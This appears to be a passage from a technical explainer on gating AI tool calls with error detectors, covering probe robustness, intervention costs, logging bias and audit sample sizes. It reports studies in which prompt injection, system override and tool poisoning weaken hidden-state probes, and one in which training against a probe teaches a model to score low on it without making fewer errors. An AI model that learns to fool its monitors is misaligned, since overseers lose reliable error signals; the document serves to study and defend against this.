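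Most of this gain came from learning each expert's usual pattern in advance. Without feedback on the expert's results, the second gate lost at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback mattered more when the expert's accuracy fell unexpectedly, but even then it added at most 0.58 points. A tool is more likely to fail without warning than to decline in a predictable pattern, so the small gain from feedback is a better guide than the total gain to what tracking could achieve.

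The system also gets the expert's results only for cases it passes on. If it stops calling a tool after a period of poor results, it gets no evidence that the tool has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring to the expert just to collect this evidence.

### Hostile input

Text written to mislead a model can make an error detector unreliable when errors matter most. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained probes on ordinary runs of AI agents and tested them on runs under three kinds of attack. The agents handled office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, and the probes had to detect tool calls that did not match the benchmark's reference calls. No probe was tested on a task that appeared in its training data.

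The table compares the AUROCs of the probes with those of the average entropy of the tokens in the tool call.

| Model | Score | No attack | Prompt injection | System override | Tool poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | Probe | 0.699 | 0.676 | 0.621 | 0.711 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | Token entropy | 0.718 | 0.723 | 0.711 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Probe | 0.621 | 0.642 | 0.575 | 0.642 |
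| Qwen2.5-7B | Token entropy | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.782 | 0.799 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Probe | 0.695 | 0.702 | 0.431 | 0.731 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Token entropy | 0.736 | 0.763 | 0.758 | 0.759 |

With Qwen2.5-14B under system override, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.431, so wrong calls tended to get slightly lower risk scores than right ones. Changing the threshold can't fix this because it doesn't change the ranking. Token entropy still had an AUROC of 0.758, and agreement between four sampled calls had one of 0.730.

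This was the only model and condition in which the probe differed significantly from the simpler scores in the main test. A second analysis found more differences, but Bhandari and Lingthep report it separately because it measures uncertainty differently. The other two kinds of attack hardly affected the probes. The probes also did worse than token entropy on ordinary runs, perhaps because they had only about 1,000 training examples across the three models, mostly divided further by task step. The experiment therefore shows that a weak probe can collapse under attack, but not whether a well-trained one would.

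Developers should include runs that contain hostile text in the test set and keep a score that needs no training, such as token entropy, as a second check. Neither step replaces security measures. If the hostile text comes from the tool, a gate that calls the tool more often when the model is uncertain will also expose the model to more of that text.

### Training a model against its own detector

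A detector can also stop working when developers use its score as a training target. If training rewards a model for low error estimates, the model may learn to produce hidden states that receive low estimates without making fewer mistakes. The detector then misses errors because it gives wrong answers low error estimates.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows this with probes that detect harmful text. Training lowered an unchanged probe's scores for both harmful and harmless text, until the average harmful text fell below the cut-off and the probe stopped flagging it. Probes refitted during training turned by up to about 90 degrees from their original direction, which shows how far the useful signal had moved. Refitting the probe mattered much more than the method used, since updating the old probe worked about as well as other variants. A new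 probe fitted to the trained model could still score its text.

For a gate, the equivalent remedy is to refit the probe on newly labelled answers after each round of training. Keeping a second detector out of training and using it only for testing is also sensible. If their results begin to diverge, the model may have learned to score well on the probe.

### Whether misses or false alarms do more harm

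Skipping the tool when the model's answer is wrong loses *f* − *c* on average, or about 0.55 in the example. Calling it when the answer is right loses *h* + *c*, or about 0.12.

In the long-document system of Zhou, Li and colleagues, misses are much worse than false alarms. They reversed two unnecessary expansions (false alarms) and two missing ones (misses), one at a time, and reran the rest of the task each time. Removing an unnecessary expansion left both answers fully correct and cut the text the model read by about 3%. Adding a missing expansion raised one answer's score from 16.7% to 66.7% and the other's from 8.3% to 75.0%, and increased the text read by 37% and 22% respectively. These four cases were selected, so they can't show the average effect of each kind of error. But the direction makes sense, because reading more of the relevant document seldom makes an answer worse.

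False alarms do more harm when the intervention disrupts work that was going well. In *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), a small model predicted whether an agent would fail. When the predicted chance of failure was above 60%, the system interrupted the agent and either undid its last action or added a warning. The paper's rule for when this helps is the threshold formula with free calls, *p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*). Here the fix rate *r* is the share of failing attempts that the interruptions rescue, and the harm rate *d* is the share of successful attempts that they ruin.

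The predictor had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. Yet on HotpotQA, undoing actions lowered the success rate of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%. GLM-4.7 was barely affected, and Qwen3-8B lost 2 to 7 percentage points depending on the method. In one comparison using Qwen3-8B, the success rate was 57% without interruptions, 51% with the predictor's interruptions, and 49% with random interruptions at the same rate. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to give a correct answer.

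Qwen3-8B did worse with interruptions than without them at every threshold from 40% to 90%. Even perfect prediction would have added only 4 to 8 points across the three agents, while running each task twice and always picking the better attempt would have added 7 to 11.

Interruptions did help on simulated household tasks, where Qwen3-8B nearly always failed. A trial of 50 tasks, run with and without interruptions, gave estimates of about 12% for *r* and 56% for *d*, which set the threshold at 82%. The agent's 89% failure rate was above that, so the rule predicted a small gain, and the largest statistically significant gain in the full test was 2.8 points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial like this before switching on any such system. Fifty tasks may be too few, though, because at an 11% success rate a single run contains only 5 or 6 successes from which to estimate *d*.

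The number of mistakes matters as well as the harm each one does. When the accurate gate in the example calls the tool on bands B and C, its 230 false alarms lose 28.5 right answers in total, while its 30 misses lose 16.5. A better detector could therefore gain more by removing false alarms, even though each miss loses over four times as many right answers.

### Acting on a good detector

A detector can identify errors almost perfectly and still be a poor guide to when to act. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong number. Across five model set-ups, probes detected the wrong number with an AUROC of at least 0.985. But they performed at about chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53, when predicting whether it would lead to a wrong final answer on a problem the model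 could otherwise solve. These last figures are imprecise because the models solved less than a third of the problems even without the wrong number.

Goel and colleagues then tried three responses when the probe raised an alarm. The table adds up their results for Qwen2.5-3B on 65 problems.

| Response to an alarm | Wrong answers rescued | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to check its work | 0 | 0 |
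| Redo the previous step | 21 | 16 |
| Try four continuations and keep the one with the lowest probe score | 4 | 1 |

Redoing the previous step had the largest net gain, 5 answers, but it spoiled almost as many answers as it corrected. The third response was safer, correcting 4 answers and spoiling none with Llama-3.1-8B, but it took about ten times as much computation. All these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

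The probe flagged nearly every corrupted problem before the model redid the step and about a third of them afterward, but accuracy did not rise by a similar amount.

### Why a live gate hides its mistakes

Once a gate is in use, the log normally contains only one kind of answer to each question. It lacks the model's unaided answer if the gate called the tool before the model drafted one, and the tool's result if the gate skipped the call.

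In the example, the accurate gate logs the model's own answers only for band A, where 6% are wrong, and tool-assisted answers for bands B and C, where 25% are wrong. The model alone would have got 270 of the 500 questions in bands B and C wrong, and the tool reduced this to 125, but comparing the two logged error rates would suggest that the tool makes things worse. A new detector trained on the logged answers would have a similar problem, since all its examples of the model working alone would be easy questions.

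A gate that scores a complete draft does better, because developers can save every draft and label it later to see whether a tool call was needed. They can measure whether the tool helped only on questions where the gate called it, because they have no tool result for the others.

The remedy is to choose a small random sample of live questions, run each one with and without the tool, and label both answers. The choice must not depend on the gate's decision. The audit takes extra computation, tool calls and labelling time, but it need not reduce accuracy, because users can still receive the answer the gate selects.

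### How many audits are enough

Suppose the detector reports an 8% chance of error for band B, and developers want to check this. They could audit 25 questions with that score and raise an alarm if the model gets 5 or more wrong without the tool. If the true error rate were 8%, they would raise a false alarm about 4.5% of the time. At the actual rate of 30%, they would raise the alarm 91% of the time. Band B makes up 30% of all questions, so a random sample would need about 83 questions to include 25 from the band.

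Showing that the estimate is wrong doesn't prove that the gate should change its decision. The table gives the approximate number of audits needed to support stronger conclusions, with about a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of finding the fault.

| What the audits must show | Audits in band B | Random audits overall |
|---|---|---|
| The error rate is above the reported 8% | 25 | 83 |
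| The error rate is above the 18% threshold | 103 | 340 |
| The tool's measured gain is greater than its cost | 285 | 950 |

The last row needs the most audits because the tool changes whether the answer is right on only 23% of the questions in band B, and some of those changes are for the worse. Developers who trust their earlier fix and harm rates can stop at the second row, but they need the third if the tool may have changed too.

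Developers would need about 130 random audits to detect the 60 errors hidden in band A's score, since those errors raise the group's error rate from 6% to 16%. The audits would show that something was wrong but not how to separate the bad answers from the good ones. To do that, developers would have to look at what the failures have in common and train a better detector.

At an audit rate of 1%, a service with 1,000 questions a day would collect 83 audits in just over a week and 950 in about three months. It could reach those totals sooner by auditing more of the questions with scores near the threshold, as long as every question keeps some chance of selection. To calculate overall estimates, the service would then have to weight each audited question by the inverse of that chance, so a question with a 1% chance counts ten times as much as one with a 10% chance.
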